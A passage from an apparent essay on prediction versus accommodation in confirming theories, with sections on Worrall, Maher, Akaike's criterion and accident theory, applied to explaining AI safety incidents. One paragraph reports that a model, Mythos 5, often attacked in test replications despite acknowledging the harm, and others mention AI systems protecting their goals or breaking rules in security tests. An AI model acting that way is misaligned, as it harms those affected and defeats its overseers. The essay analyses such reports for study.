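If the slits are 0.1 mm apart, the screen is a metre away, and the fringe is 5.89 mm from the centre, the wavelength is 589 nanometres. If the fringe had been 7 mm from the centre, the physicist would have calculated a wavelength of 700 nanometres and still believed that light is a wave.

The measurement is therefore excellent evidence for the specific theory that sodium light is a wave of 589 nanometres, but only for someone who already accepts that light is a wave. It gives a doubter no reason to accept that light is a wave. Worrall calls such support conditional. He calls support unconditional when it extends to the general theory, or core, behind the specific one. The same distinction applies to the arithmetic above. For someone already certain of F, the five outcomes raise the probability of the fitted version from 1/1,024 to certainty, which is as strong as conditional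 support can be. But the same outcomes lower the odds of F against C by a factor of 172.

Worrall was answering critics who had found cases in which data support a hypothesis built from them. One of these is Howson's urn, which contains black and white balls in an unknown proportion. If someone draws a ball 1,000 times, putting it back each time, and gets a white one 620 times, the obvious hypothesis is that 62% of the balls are white, give or take three points. The draws are good evidence for that hypothesis even though they suggested it. But they support the estimate on the assumption that the proportion of white balls is fixed, and nobody would cite the 62% figure as a reason to believe that assumption.

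Creationists can build a theory from data by the same steps. Someone who believes that God created the world in 4004 BC, much as it is now, can follow the Victorian naturalist Philip Gosse and add that God put the fossils in the rocks. The believer then learns a little more about what God created from each new fossil. The fossils give someone who is going to be a creationist anyway a very good reason to accept Gosse's version, but they give no one a reason to be a creationist. The logic is the same as in the case of sodium light, except that physicists had independent evidence for the wave theory.

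Another of Worrall's examples is closer to re-binding. Immanuel Velikovsky claimed that a piece of Jupiter had broken off and repeatedly passed close to the Earth, causing Old Testament events such as the parting of the Red Sea. Other peoples who kept records at the time should have noted similar disasters, but several had not. Velikovsky explained that these peoples had suffered collective amnesia because the disasters were so terrible. He decided which peoples had amnesia by checking which lacked suitable records. This gave his theory one free parameter per people, with two settings. For ten peoples, it would have had 2¹⁰ versions, again 1,024, and one of them was certain to fit the records.

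### How support reaches the core

Worrall describes two ways a result can support the core as well as a specific version. In the simpler one, the specific version implies a further result that nobody needed in order to build it. Once the physicist has worked out the wavelength of sodium light from the two-slit experiment, the wave theory implies exactly where the fringes should fall with one slit. If they had fallen elsewhere, no adjustment of the wavelength could have made the theory fit both experiments.

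The wave theory of light passed a more impressive test of this kind. Augustin Fresnel and François Arago found that the fringes from two slits disappear when the two beams are oppositely polarised. Believers in waves had supposed that light vibrates along its direction of travel, and this result more or less forced them to conclude that it vibrates across it. People who did not believe in waves had no reason to change their minds until William Rowan Hamilton worked out that such waves should behave in particular ways in certain crystals, and Humphrey Lloyd confirmed it by experiment. Similarly, the irregular orbit of Uranus gave only conditional support to the version of Newton's theory with an eighth planet, while the observation of Neptune supported Newton's theory itself.

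Worrall in effect scores a theory by counting the results it predicts beyond those used to fit it. Suppose the only evidence about light is the one-slit and two-slit measurements for sodium. The wave theory scores one, because its supporters must use one result, either one, to fix the wavelength and can then predict the other. The theory that light consists of particles scores zero if its supporters need both results to adjust the forces on the particles. A theory that implied both results without any fitting would score two.

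The second way is for a result to follow almost directly from the core. Seen from the Earth, Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but from time to time it moves westward for a while, which astronomers call retrograde motion. In Ptolemy's astronomy the Earth stood still, and a planet travelling round it on a single circle would never turn back. Ptolemaic astronomers therefore placed Mars on a smaller circle, an epicycle, whose centre moved round the larger one, and they chose the epicycle's size and speed to reproduce the retrograde motion. Copernicus had both planets circling the Sun. The Earth moves faster on a smaller orbit, so it regularly overtakes Mars, which makes Mars appear to go backwards for a while.

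On Worrall's account, retrograde motion unconditionally supports the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun. It supports Ptolemy's epicycles only for someone who already believes that the Earth stands still. Astronomers had known about retrograde motion for centuries before Copernicus, but Worrall thinks this makes no difference, because support depends on whether anyone needed the result to construct the theory. He limits the claim to the fact that planets turn back at all, since Copernicus needed many epicycles of his own to get the details right.

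The Ptolemaic construction had more content than its reputation suggests. It implies that Mars is nearest to the Earth, and so brightest, while moving backwards, and people can roughly check the same pattern with the naked eye for some planets. As far as Worrall can tell, no Ptolemaic astronomer noticed this consequence. Noticing it would not have saved the theory, because Copernicus's theory implies the same thing.

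The second route is weakest at the word "almost", because Duhem's argument applies to Copernicus as well, as Worrall admits. Someone could suppose that Mars sits on an epicycle that begins to turn only when the Earth overtakes it, and turns just enough to hide the effect. Worrall calls this assumption monstrous, and it is, but that judgment depends on a sense of which assumptions are natural. Lipton worried that people judge this badly when the theory is their own. Worrall also claims little justification for the final step. He relies on the intuition that such success would be a miracle if the theory were completely wrong, and he infers only that the theory is "along the right lines". Philosophers still discuss how good the evidence for Copernicus was in his own time. Crupi (2025), in *The Case of Early Copernicanism*, considers whether predictive success vindicated the early Copernicans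 or whether they were lucky.

In the over-persistence account of the Claude incidents, the strength of the tendency is the same kind of parameter as the wavelength of sodium light. The account's defender set it using Anthropic's tests, so those tests support the resulting version only for someone who already accepts over-persistence. The defender did not use the simulated replications of the UK AISI incident to set the strength, so they can test that setting. Mythos 5 often attacked in these replications despite acknowledging the harm, as we would expect if the tendency were strong enough to override doubts. This result supports over-persistence even for someone who does not already accept it, but only weakly, because the same model had supplied part of the evidence for the setting and a model with foreign goals would probably have attacked too.

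### Overfitting and Akaike's criterion

Worrall deliberately considered only theories that strictly imply their results. But most data contain errors, and a theory can fit such data too well. The psychologists Pitt and Myung, in *When a good fit can be bad*, warn that a computational model of a mental process may match the data because of properties that have nothing to do with how the mind works. They recommend choosing between models by how well their fit carries over to new data.

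Suppose the true relationship between two quantities is a smooth curve, but measurement errors push each point on the graph a little above or below it. A parabola has three adjustable parameters, which let it follow the general shape. A polynomial of degree ten has eleven, so it can bend towards individual points and will always come at least as close to them as the parabola. But some of what it follows is error, which is called overfitting, and the next set of measurements will contain different errors.

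In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to estimate how well a model will predict new data of the same kind. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, the score of a model M is:

log P(data | L(M)) − k

L(M) is the curve in M that fits the data best, and k is the number of adjustable parameters. The first term, the log-likelihood, is the natural logarithm of the probability of the data given that curve, so a score nearer zero is better. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober brought the criterion to philosophers' attention in 1994 as a solution to the old problem of how to balance simplicity against closeness of fit.

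Suppose the best parabola has a log-likelihood of −52 and the best polynomial of degree ten has one of −47. The polynomial fits better by 5, which means that it makes the data e⁵, or about 148, times as probable. After the deduction for parameters, however, the parabola scores −52 − 3 = −55 and the polynomial −47 − 11 = −58. The eight extra parameters needed to improve the log-likelihood by more than 8, and they improved it by 5. The criterion therefore favours the parabola for predicting new measurements. (Statistical software usually multiplies the score by −2, which makes these 110 and 116, with the lower figure better.)

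The estimate is right on average but may be wrong for any particular pair of curves, and it concerns predictive accuracy, not truth. Dowe, Gardner and Oppy, who are Bayesians, argue in *Bayes not Bust!* that Akaike's criterion is inadequate for many statistical problems. They prefer Minimum Message Length, which chooses the theory that allows the shortest message describing first the theory and then the data with the theory's help. A rough version works for the five cases. Once someone has named framework F, it takes 10 bits to specify one of its 1,024 versions, and the outcomes then need no further description. Under C no version needs specifying, and an efficient code describes five hits in about 2.6 bits. The difference is 7.4 bits, and 2 to the power of 7.4 is about 172, the same figure as before, because message lengths here are probabilities on a logarithmic scale.

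### Prediction as a sign that nobody overfitted

Using these methods requires knowing what the theory is and how many parameters it has. An outsider often knows only that a theory fits, and perhaps something about how it was developed. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, argue that prediction becomes informative in this situation.

They imagine two scientists who end up with the same data. Penny Predictor had seen only the first part when she proposed her theory, which then accurately predicted the rest. Annie Accommodator had all the data before she proposed a theory that fits them. If Penny's theory had overfitted the first part, it would have absorbed errors found only in that part and would probably have done badly on the rest. Because it did well, she probably struck a sensible balance between simplicity and fit. Annie's success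 isn't evidence that she did the same, because her theory would fit the data even if it overfitted them.

Penny's theory is not always the better bet. If the two women proposed the same theory, it will do equally well in future whoever proposed it. If they proposed different theories and an outsider can work out the Akaike scores of both, knowing who predicted the data tells the outsider nothing more. Penny's prediction is useful when the outsider does not know which theories they proposed or what method they used. On this view, accommodation is a poor method only when the person doing it takes no precautions against overfitting, such as deducting a point for each parameter. Hitchcock and Sober take no position on how often real science resembles each of these situations.

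This is a form of weak predictivism, the view that successful prediction matters as a symptom of something else that is good about a theory. Patrick Maher gives the example of someone who correctly calls 99 coin tosses in advance, and he treats this success as a symptom of a reliable method. The argument rests on two inequalities between likelihoods, and Lee (2011), in *Hitchcock and Sober on Weak Predictivism*, contends that there is no good reason to believe the second. He also finds that the argument has an implication that favours accommodation, which its defenders are unlikely to have wanted.

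The strength of an argument from symptoms depends on its likelihoods. If balanced theories predict new data well 80% of the time and overfitted ones 20% of the time, a successful prediction multiplies the odds of balance by four. But if the new data repeat the peculiarities of the old, as may happen when five incidents all come from one company's test environment, an overfitted theory might succeed 70% of the time. The same success would then multiply the odds by only 1.14. Anyone making this argument has to defend figures like these for the field in question, and nobody has the records needed to calculate them for explanations of AI incidents.

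### Frameworks made of words

Hitchcock and Sober extend their account beyond curves, suggesting that a scientific theory's claims about what exists can work like adjustable parameters. For instance, the idea that the Sun is at the centre becomes a definite astronomy only after someone has filled in many details. The same is true of a framework about AI systems that protect their goals. But while a polynomial of degree ten has eleven coefficients, there is no agreed way to count the adjustable parameters in the word "protect".

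A framework's wording does not show how many free choices its users have made. If one group decides what "protect" means once and another decides again for each of five cases, the first has made one free choice and the second has made five, though both may publish the same sentence. A critic has to count the choices by looking at how people have applied the framework.

The probability of 0.25 also depends on dividing each case into four outcomes. Suppose a critic divides it into two, the outcome C favours and everything else, and again assumes that F gives each the same probability. Each hit now has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, and five hits favour C by about 5 to 1 instead of 172 to 1. Neither division is the correct one. With a polynomial, the measurements determine what could have happened, but with an incident report someone has to decide what the alternatives were, and a critic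 who lists many fine distinctions can make any vague framework look very bad.

Even with an agreed count, the size of the penalty depends on the method. In the five-case example, Akaike's formula deducts F's five bindings from its best version's log-likelihood of 0, which leaves −5. C, with two misses, scores about −5.7. The formula therefore puts F slightly ahead, whereas Bayes' rule favoured C by 3.5 to 1. But the formula's derivation assumes far more data than parameters, and F has one parameter for each result, as does any framework that people re-bind for every incident.

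Counting adjustable parameters doesn't always measure flexibility in mathematics either. The curve y = sin(ax) has only one, a, but for almost any finite set of points along the horizontal axis, and any heights between −1 and 1, some value of a brings the curve arbitrarily close to all of those heights. A framework could likewise have a single term so flexible that it can fit as many cases as a hundred ordinary terms.

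For verbal frameworks, the figure of 172 to 1 indicates the direction and rough size of the effect, but we should not expect to compute an equivalent for a real dispute. A cruder substitute for counting parameters is to describe a case, without its outcome, to several people who know the framework well and ask each of them what the framework implies. If they divide evenly among four answers, 0.25 is a fair estimate of the probability the framework implied for whichever outcome occurred. If nine out of ten name the same outcome, the framework's users have committed to that prediction and should count a different outcome as evidence against the framework.

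## Whether it matters that the prediction came first

Philosophers have disagreed since the nineteenth century about whether a result is stronger evidence for a theory when someone predicted it in advance. The dispute began over theories about things nobody could observe, which critics complained anyone could adjust to fit any data. William Whewell, an English philosopher and historian of science, answered that some of these theories had also predicted phenomena nobody had yet seen. He argued that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result can't have done so by chance and must therefore be true.

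The philosopher John Stuart Mill rejected the view that a successful prediction counts for more because it came before the data. He wrote that such successes were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar", and found it strange that scientific thinkers should put much weight on them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist John Maynard Keynes suggested in 1921 why the mistake is tempting. Someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason for believing it, and that reason strengthens the hypothesis. If the hypothesis was only a guess, having made it before seeing the data adds nothing to its value.

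Suppose a researcher argues, from how companies train AI models, that a model will keep trying when its task becomes impossible, and later tests support this. A colleague sees the test results and makes the same claim based only on them. On Keynes's view, the researcher's claim is better supported than the colleague's, but only because of the argument about training. If the colleague adopts that argument too, their claims are equally well supported, regardless of who published first.

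### What a prediction could be a sign of

Strong predictivism is the view that prediction is better in itself, so the same result supports the same theory more if the theorist did not use it to build the theory. Weak predictivists, such as Hitchcock and Sober, value prediction only as a sign of something else. A strong predictivist who already knew everything else relevant about the theory and the data would still want to know which came first, whereas a weak predictivist usually wouldn't need to.

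Most predictivists now defend the weak view. Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, points out that predictivism seems to make ignorance a virtue, because a theorist would do better not to know a relevant fact than to know it and use it. He asks whether we should have less confidence in general relativity if Einstein had happened to know about the bending of starlight and had used it. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, objects to the strong view because standard accounts of what justifies a belief are based on things such as perception and coherence, and none of them includes how anyone came up with a hypothesis.

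Weak predictivists disagree about what a successful prediction indicates. Lipton thought it indicated an absence of fudging, Hitchcock and Sober an absence of overfitting, and Maher a reliable method.

### Ninety-nine coin tosses

Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, imagines an ordinary coin that lands in no apparent pattern. One person watches 99 tosses, lists the results correctly, and predicts heads for the 100th. Another predicts all 100 results before the first toss, including heads for the 100th, and gets the first 99 right. Both give the same list, and the same 99 results agree with it. Yet the people Maher talked to gave the first person's prediction of heads a probability of about 1/2 and the second person's a probability close to 1.

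Let H be the full list of 100 results, E the 99 observed results, M the fact that the person's method produced H, and O the fact that the person had E to work from. Maher set out to prove that, under certain assumptions:

P(H | M, E, not O) > P(H | M, E, O)

To keep the mathematics simple, he assumed that a method either always gives the right answer or does no better than chance. If r is the probability, after the 99 tosses, that the person's method is reliable, the probability that the 100th call is right is:

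r + (1 − r) × 1/2

For the watcher, r does not change, because anyone can read back a list. It started close to zero, so the answer is about 1/2. For the caller, a reliable method would certainly have got all 99 tosses right, while guessing would have done so with probability (1/2)⁹⁹. The odds that the caller's method is reliable therefore rise by a factor of 2⁹⁹, or about 6 × 10²⁹. Even someone who initially thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that the caller could foresee coin tosses should now be practically certain of it.

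Shorter records are much weaker evidence. From the same starting point, ten correct predictions would raise the probability of a reliable method to only 0.1%, twenty to 51% and thirty to 99.9%. A safety researcher should start with a higher probability than someone who claims to foresee coin tosses. If a reader gives the researcher a one in ten chance of having a reliable method, five correct predictions between two equally likely outcomes raise it to 78%, provided the predictions are independent and the reader knows about any wrong ones.

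Maher thought it a merit of his account that it identifies conditions in which prediction has no advantage. A reader who is already sure that the method is reliable, or that it is worthless, learns nothing new about it from a successful prediction. How the comparison is set up can also reverse the result. Suppose an experimenter tosses the coin 100 times in secret, and shows people the first 99 results only if the 100th was heads. People who forecast heads are then certain to be right if they have seen the results and certain to be wrong if they haven't. Maher also had to assume that people with reliable methods are at least as willing to make forecasts as people who are guessing. If careful researchers mostly decline to forecast and careless ones do it freely, the fact that someone made a forecast is evidence against their method.

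Maher's historical example was Dmitri Mendeleev, who arranged the 62 elements in his table of 1871 by atomic weight and found that their properties recurred. Mendeleev claimed that the gaps in the pattern belonged to undiscovered elements, and described three of them in detail. Chemists were sceptical because they had seen people look for patterns among the elements before. When John Newlands presented one in 1866, someone asked whether he had tried arranging the elements alphabetically. Then a French chemist found gallium, which matched one of Mendeleev's descriptions, and confidence in his other predictions rose sharply. Scandium and germanium were discovered later and matched the other two. Maher argues that one more element fitting the pattern can't explain such a change of attitude, and that chemists must have been impressed because Mendeleev had predicted it.

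This is good evidence that chemists treated gallium differently from the other elements, but weaker evidence that the timing of the prediction impressed them. Mendeleev had used the 62 elements to construct his table and had not used gallium, so chemists who cared only about whether an element had been used in this way would have reacted the same way. Worrall made a similar reply to Maher in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2014), arguing that Maher had found no scientifically significant way in which the order of theory and evidence counts.

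### When everyone can see the pattern

The philosopher Marc Lange changed the coin example so that the 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads. The watcher and the caller both forecast that the alternation will continue, and we trust the caller little or no more than the watcher, even though the caller predicted the tosses and the watcher accommodated them. Lange concluded that the difference in the original example did not come from prediction as such.

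He traced it to what the philosopher Nelson Goodman called an arbitrary conjunction, a set of joined claims, none of which supports the others. In "The Sun contains helium, and 17 is a prime number," confirming the first claim gives no support to the second. A patternless list of tosses also looks like an arbitrary conjunction, so 99 correct entries give no reason to trust the 100th. But if someone predicted those 99 entries, something we have not noticed probably connects them. When the tosses alternate, we can see the connection without relying on the predictor's success.

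Lange's point applies to frameworks whose terms people reinterpret from case to case. If "protect" means refusing in one case, complying in the next and stalling in a third, the framework's users have joined three separate explanations with one word, and the success of the explanation about refusing is no reason to trust the one about stalling. When the users fit the outcomes in afterwards, that word is the only connection anyone has found between them. Predicting all three outcomes beforehand would have given a reader reason to suspect a real connection that the users had failed to put into words.

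Coin tosses may be a poor model for science. Schindler, in *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, repeats David Harker's objection that confirming a theory is quite unlike guessing tosses, and adds that tosses are inherently unpredictable, while the subject matter of a theory is not. The caller in Maher's example also gives no reasons, so others can assess only the record of success. Scientists normally publish their reasons, and readers can judge those directly.

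### The theorist as archer

Several philosophers have noticed a mistake in another common argument for predictivism, which holds that if nobody built a theory to fit a result, only the theory's truth can explain why it fits. Whether a theory implies a result is a matter of logic, so nothing about the theorist could explain it. We need to explain instead why the theorist picked a theory that implies the result rather than one of the many that don't.

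Roger White suggested in 2003 that there are two possible explanations for why a theory implies a result. The theorist may have designed it to do so, or the theorist's way of choosing theories may be reliably aimed at the truth. White compared the theorist to an archer. Hitting the target from a distance is evidence of good aim, but pushing the arrow in by hand is not, though the archer may still be an excellent shot.

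White considered this a form of strong predictivism because he thought even a fully informed scientist would learn something from a successful prediction. Scientists can know all the evidence and still be unsure how reliable their instruments and their own standards of judgement are, and each success gives them a little more reason to trust both. This is plausible, but the prediction is still valuable as a sign of something else. White's account differs from Maher's mainly in holding that no one can ever do without that sign.

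The philosopher Eric Barnes focuses on who endorsed a theory rather than who constructed it. On his account, a known consequence of a theory counts as predicted if a scientist publicly gave the theory a high probability without relying on observations of that consequence. Prediction is therefore a matter of degree, because people can endorse a theory more or less strongly. Someone who lists a possible AI failure among thirty others has predicted it far more weakly than someone who said it was likely and explained why. A successful prediction supports both the theory and the background beliefs that led the scientist to endorse it.

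### Data used to build a theory

The most extreme position in the dispute is the null support thesis, which holds that a theory gains no support from the evidence it was built to fit. Ronald Giere argued for it in 1984, reasoning that such facts "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis". If a theorist was always going to adjust the hypothesis until it agreed with the facts, the agreement was never in doubt.

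Howson answered that Giere had confused an experiment with its result. The experiment could have come out differently, so in that sense there was a risk. But a stated hypothesis has fixed content, so a given result either contradicts it or does not. It makes no sense to ask whether that result had a chance to contradict it.

His counterexample was the urn that gave 620 white balls in 1,000 draws. A proportion of 62% makes those draws about 28 times as probable as a proportion of 58% would, and about four trillion times as probable as 50% would. Because the estimate of 62% came from the draws, the null support thesis implies that they give it no support, which is plainly wrong.

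Dellsén shows that the thesis also has the absurd consequence that correcting a theory's mistake can leave it with less support. Suppose a framework correctly predicts ten results but fails on an eleventh, and its users then revise it to fit all eleven. The thesis implies that the new version has no support, because they designed it to fit every result. The old version would keep the support of the ten results it predicted, even though everyone knows it is wrong about the eleventh.

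Bayes' rule can seem to agree with the null support thesis, at least for facts that everyone knows. If someone is already certain of a fact e, then P(e) = 1 and P(h | e) = P(h), so e gives hypothesis h no support. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. Howson proposed calculating the probabilities as if e were not yet known, which would allow Mercury's orbit to support general relativity. The solution is reasonable, but it requires people to work out what they would have expected if they had not known e. This is easy for an urn but hard to do honestly for an AI incident that someone has just read about in detail.

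### An advantage for accommodation

Dellsén argues that, other things being equal, accommodated data are more likely to be accurate than predicted data. A scientist who has publicly predicted a result has a motive to make the data agree with it, by inventing measurements, dropping awkward ones or seeing what isn't there. That motive is absent when the scientist has no hypothesis yet and can get a good fit honestly by choosing one to suit the data.

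Self-deception is enough to cause the problem. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which he claimed made electric sparks slightly brighter. More than 40 French scientists reported that they had also seen the effect. N-rays do not exist, but Blondlot and at least some of the others probably believed what they reported. Deliberate fraud also happens. Dellsén cites a review of surveys in which about 2% of scientists admitted they had fabricated, falsified or modified data, and 14% said they knew of colleagues who had.

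To work out what this does to the hypothesis, Dellsén uses a version of Bayes' rule for uncertain data, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised:

new P(H) = P(H | D) × new P(D) + P(H | not D) × new P(not D)

D is the claim that the data are accurate. Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 0.8 if D is true and 0.3 if D is false. A reader who is 98% confident in D should give the hypothesis a probability of 0.79, and a reader who is 90% confident should give it 0.75. The effect is small here, and it disappears if the reader is certain of D, for example because they gathered the data themselves.

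Dellsén does not claim that accommodation is better overall. Prediction may be a sign of a reliable method at the same time as accommodation is a sign of honest data, and he sees no general way to tell which matters more. He suspects this is usual in science.

Dellsén's argument depends on the hypothesis not having existed when someone collected the data, but safety frameworks often do exist by then. A researcher who already believes that AI systems protect their goals has a motive to find cases of it, and can still redefine "protect" to fit disappointing results. The resulting explanation has the weaknesses of both prediction and accommodation, because the researcher had a reason to shade the data and the freedom to adjust the theory. The advantage Dellsén describes does apply to records made by people with no stake in the framework, such as a software company's routine logs of an intrusion.

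Syrjänen goes further and rejects the preference for prediction. He accepts that people who accommodate data may overfit, fudge or hunt for chance correlations, but he thinks prediction has comparable problems. He considers any advantage prediction has to be modest, and argues that accommodating more data can often outweigh it. He would judge a theory by how much it implies about the world without anyone building those results into it, regardless of whether the theory or the data came first.

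He also doubts that a successful prediction is strong evidence of truth when many theorists are competing. In Maher's coin example, the chance that one person will guess ten tosses correctly is 1 in 1,024, but if 1,000 people try, there is a 62% chance that at least one will succeed. A reader who hears only from the winner will be far too impressed. Many people now make forecasts about AI, and those whose forecasts came true have the most reason to mention them.

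### Whether scientists prefer predictions

Historians of science have studied how scientists reacted to famous predictions, with mixed results. Stephen Brush found that physicists gave general relativity no particular extra credit for predicting the bending of starlight before anyone measured it, and he reached similar conclusions about the revival of the Big Bang theory. He did find that Mendeleev's predictions impressed chemists in Britain and America, though Worrall and Eric Scerri dispute this. Worrall's best-known case is Fresnel's wave theory of light, which implied that a bright spot should appear in the middle of a small disc's shadow. Others confirmed this surprising prediction, but according to Worrall, scientists paid more attention to how well Fresnel explained the long-known fringes at the edge of a shadow.

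Schindler asked scientists directly. He surveyed 214 natural scientists, 278 social scientists and 86 philosophers of science, and one of his questions was which kind of evidence is better for a scientific theory:

| Answer | Natural scientists | Social scientists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New phenomena correctly predicted | 54.7% | 36.4% | 54.7% |
| Both count the same | 33.6% | 42.5% | 32.6% |
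| Known phenomena explained | 11.7% | 21.1% | 12.8% |

A small majority of natural scientists therefore preferred predictions, and most social scientists did not. The respondents may have been unusually interested in such questions, and scientists may not assess theories the way they say they do in a survey. The question also contrasted new phenomena with known ones, so the answers don't show what respondents think about known results that nobody used to build the theory.

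People outside science are divided as well. Strittmatter, Dewitt and Lagnado (2023), in *Do people prefer prediction over accommodation?*, gave 101 people a story about two doctors who disagreed about a patient. One made a diagnosis and correctly predicted which three of twenty routine tests would be positive. The other saw the results before naming a different disease. On average, participants rated the doctor who made the prediction as somewhat more reliable. But when they explained how probable they thought each diagnosis was, 29 favoured that doctor, 13 favoured the one who had waited for the results, and 59 had no preference. Some of the 13 worried that a doctor who had already made a prediction would only look for confirmation. Maher's contrast between 1/2 and nearly 1 was much larger, but his caller had made 99 correct predictions and this doctor only one.

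*Prediction versus Accommodation in Economics* argues that economists should demand predictions more often than they do. After the dollar rises, many explanations are plausible, such as good manufacturing figures, expected changes in interest rates or political trouble abroad, but far fewer people will have forecast the rise. A successful prediction therefore does more to distinguish a hypothesis from its rivals.

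The paper lists four situations in which accommodation is good enough. There may be no plausible rival explanation, as when the rapid growth of the money supply is used to explain Germany's hyperinflation in 1923. Everyone may already accept the theory and need the data only to measure something, such as the mass of a newly found moon. Further evidence about the past may favour one explanation over another. Or the data may come from a controlled experiment designed to exclude rival explanations.

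A claim that there is no plausible rival should be checked, because a field can create that impression by refusing to consider certain explanations. The paper describes a well-regarded model of how money affects income. Its creators did not compare it with any explanation outside orthodox economic theory, or cite a famous earlier account of the same facts that breaks the orthodox rules. Safety researchers could do the same if they compared only explanations that describe models as having goals, and never considered that an instruction was unclear or the test software had failed.

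### When a reader of safety research should care

Whether the prediction came first matters most when the reader can't see how someone arrived at an explanation. An incident report need not list the explanations its writers tried and dropped, and they may not remember all of them. A dated forecast is then useful for the reason Maher gave, as evidence about a method that nobody can inspect. If the writers publish the explanations they considered and the rules they used to choose between them, a reader can assess the method directly, and the date adds less.

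The timing of a prediction also matters more for a flexible theory than for a rigid one. Anthropic's hypothesis that Mythos 5 kept going because it had already started required the model's three stopping rates to fall in one particular order, and they did. Three different rates can fall in six orders, so the result would be some evidence for the hypothesis even if the company had thought of it after seeing the result. Defenders of the over-persistence account can choose a strength for the tendency that fits either a model that stops or one that carries on, so a reader needs to know whether they chose it before seeing what the model did.

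Selective reporting can spoil either kind of evidence. The statistician Leslie Kish described a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. It found several high correlations, but with so many comparisons some would probably have appeared by chance. Similarly, someone who makes twenty independent predictions, each with a 5% chance of coming true by luck, has a 64% chance of at least one success to publicise. A date shows that the successful prediction came first, but readers also need to know how many other predictions the person made.

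The cases may also be a selected sample. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation*, the philosopher Peter Achinstein thinks predictivism only seems plausible because of other factors, such as the procedure used to select the evidence. Suppose a framework's supporters predict that the next published report about an AI agent in a security test will describe it breaking the rules. If companies publish reports only when an agent has broken the rules, the prediction is certain to come true whether or not the framework is right. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, even if the supporters made the prediction years in advance.

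## Accident theories and safety checks that could not report danger

Investigators seldom study plants where nothing went wrong, so theories of industrial accidents come largely from plants that had accidents. Two theories have dominated the subject since the 1980s. Normal accident theory holds that some technologies will have accidents however hard people try to prevent them. High reliability theory holds that some organisations run dangerous technology safely because of how they work.

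### Complexity and coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, where over half of a reactor's core melted. As Perrow recounts in *Accidents, Normal*, four things failed. Three had failed before, and the fourth was a new safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of these failures alone, but together they interacted in a way nobody had foreseen. The operators received correct but misleading readings and followed their training, which made matters worse.

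Perrow attributed this to two properties of the plant. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly understand. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is complex, while an assembly line is not. A system is tightly coupled if its processes run fast and in a fixed order, with little slack, so that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. A dam is tightly coupled but not complex, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can take over from an absent one.

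Perrow argued that in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures will sooner or later combine to defeat the safeguards. He called this a system accident, and described it as normal because it follows from the system's design, not because it is common. In most accidents, by contrast, a component fails and people could have prevented the harm. He also saw a dilemma in running complex, tightly coupled systems. Tight coupling requires central control, because only the top levels can see the whole system, but complexity requires local control, because only the operators can make sense of odd small failures. He concluded that society should abandon, shrink or redesign the systems that could kill hundreds of people at once.

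High reliability theorists, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, replied that some organisations manage both kinds of control. They studied organisations including American air traffic control and aircraft carriers. A carrier has a strict chain of command, yet the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the features such researchers recommend, including local authority to respond to danger, a strong safety culture, learning from near misses, and redundancy (backups for people and equipment).

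The theories conflict most directly over redundancy. Perrow thought that backups add complexity and encourage people to take risks. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give an example that fits his view. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

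### Why the record has not settled the dispute

*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, by Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, asks whether a plane crash shows that Perrow is right or a falling crash rate shows that his opponents are. It asks the same question about the near misses with American nuclear weapons collected by the political scientist Scott Sagan, which can be taken as proof of luck or of how well the defences worked. Sagan compared Perrow's theory with high reliability theory on these cases and, by Perrow's account, found high reliability theory inadequate. People also disagreed about what Three Mile Island showed. Perrow noted in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* that supporters of nuclear power, such as the physicist Edward Teller, took the accident as proof that operators could contain the effects.

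Part of the trouble is that the word "inevitable" is compatible with very different accident rates. If a technology has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a system accident each year, an accident is practically certain in the long run, but there is a 94% chance of none in the first 60 years. Sixty years without an accident would therefore be almost no evidence against the theory. If Perrow had put the chance at 5% a year, the probability of 60 years without an accident would have been under 5%, and such a record would have counted heavily against his theory.

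Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, reach the same conclusion in general terms, that no accident-free record rules out a future accident. They add that an analyst can often determine whether a normal accident occurred by choosing where to draw the boundary of "the system". They still want engineers to learn the theory because, they argue, even if it is a truism, society does not act as though it were true.

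High reliability theory has a similar weakness. Roberts proposed calling an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac and colleagues object that almost every organisation passes this test, because a hazardous plant could arguably fail at any second. They would instead compare accident rates for a given activity over a given period. Aircraft carrier landings, a favourite example of high reliability, look rather dangerous on that measure.

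Perrow narrowed the disagreement in his reply to one attempt at reconciliation. According to *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia, 2009), he repeated that normal accidents are inevitable whether or not an organisation follows high reliability practices. He can therefore accept that the practices make accidents rarer, provided the rate never reaches zero. But no finite record can distinguish a rate of zero from a very low one. *Debates and politics in safety science* (Haavik, 2021) finds that the core arguments have changed little for years and that the main issues remain open.

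### Ill-defined terms and a circular chart

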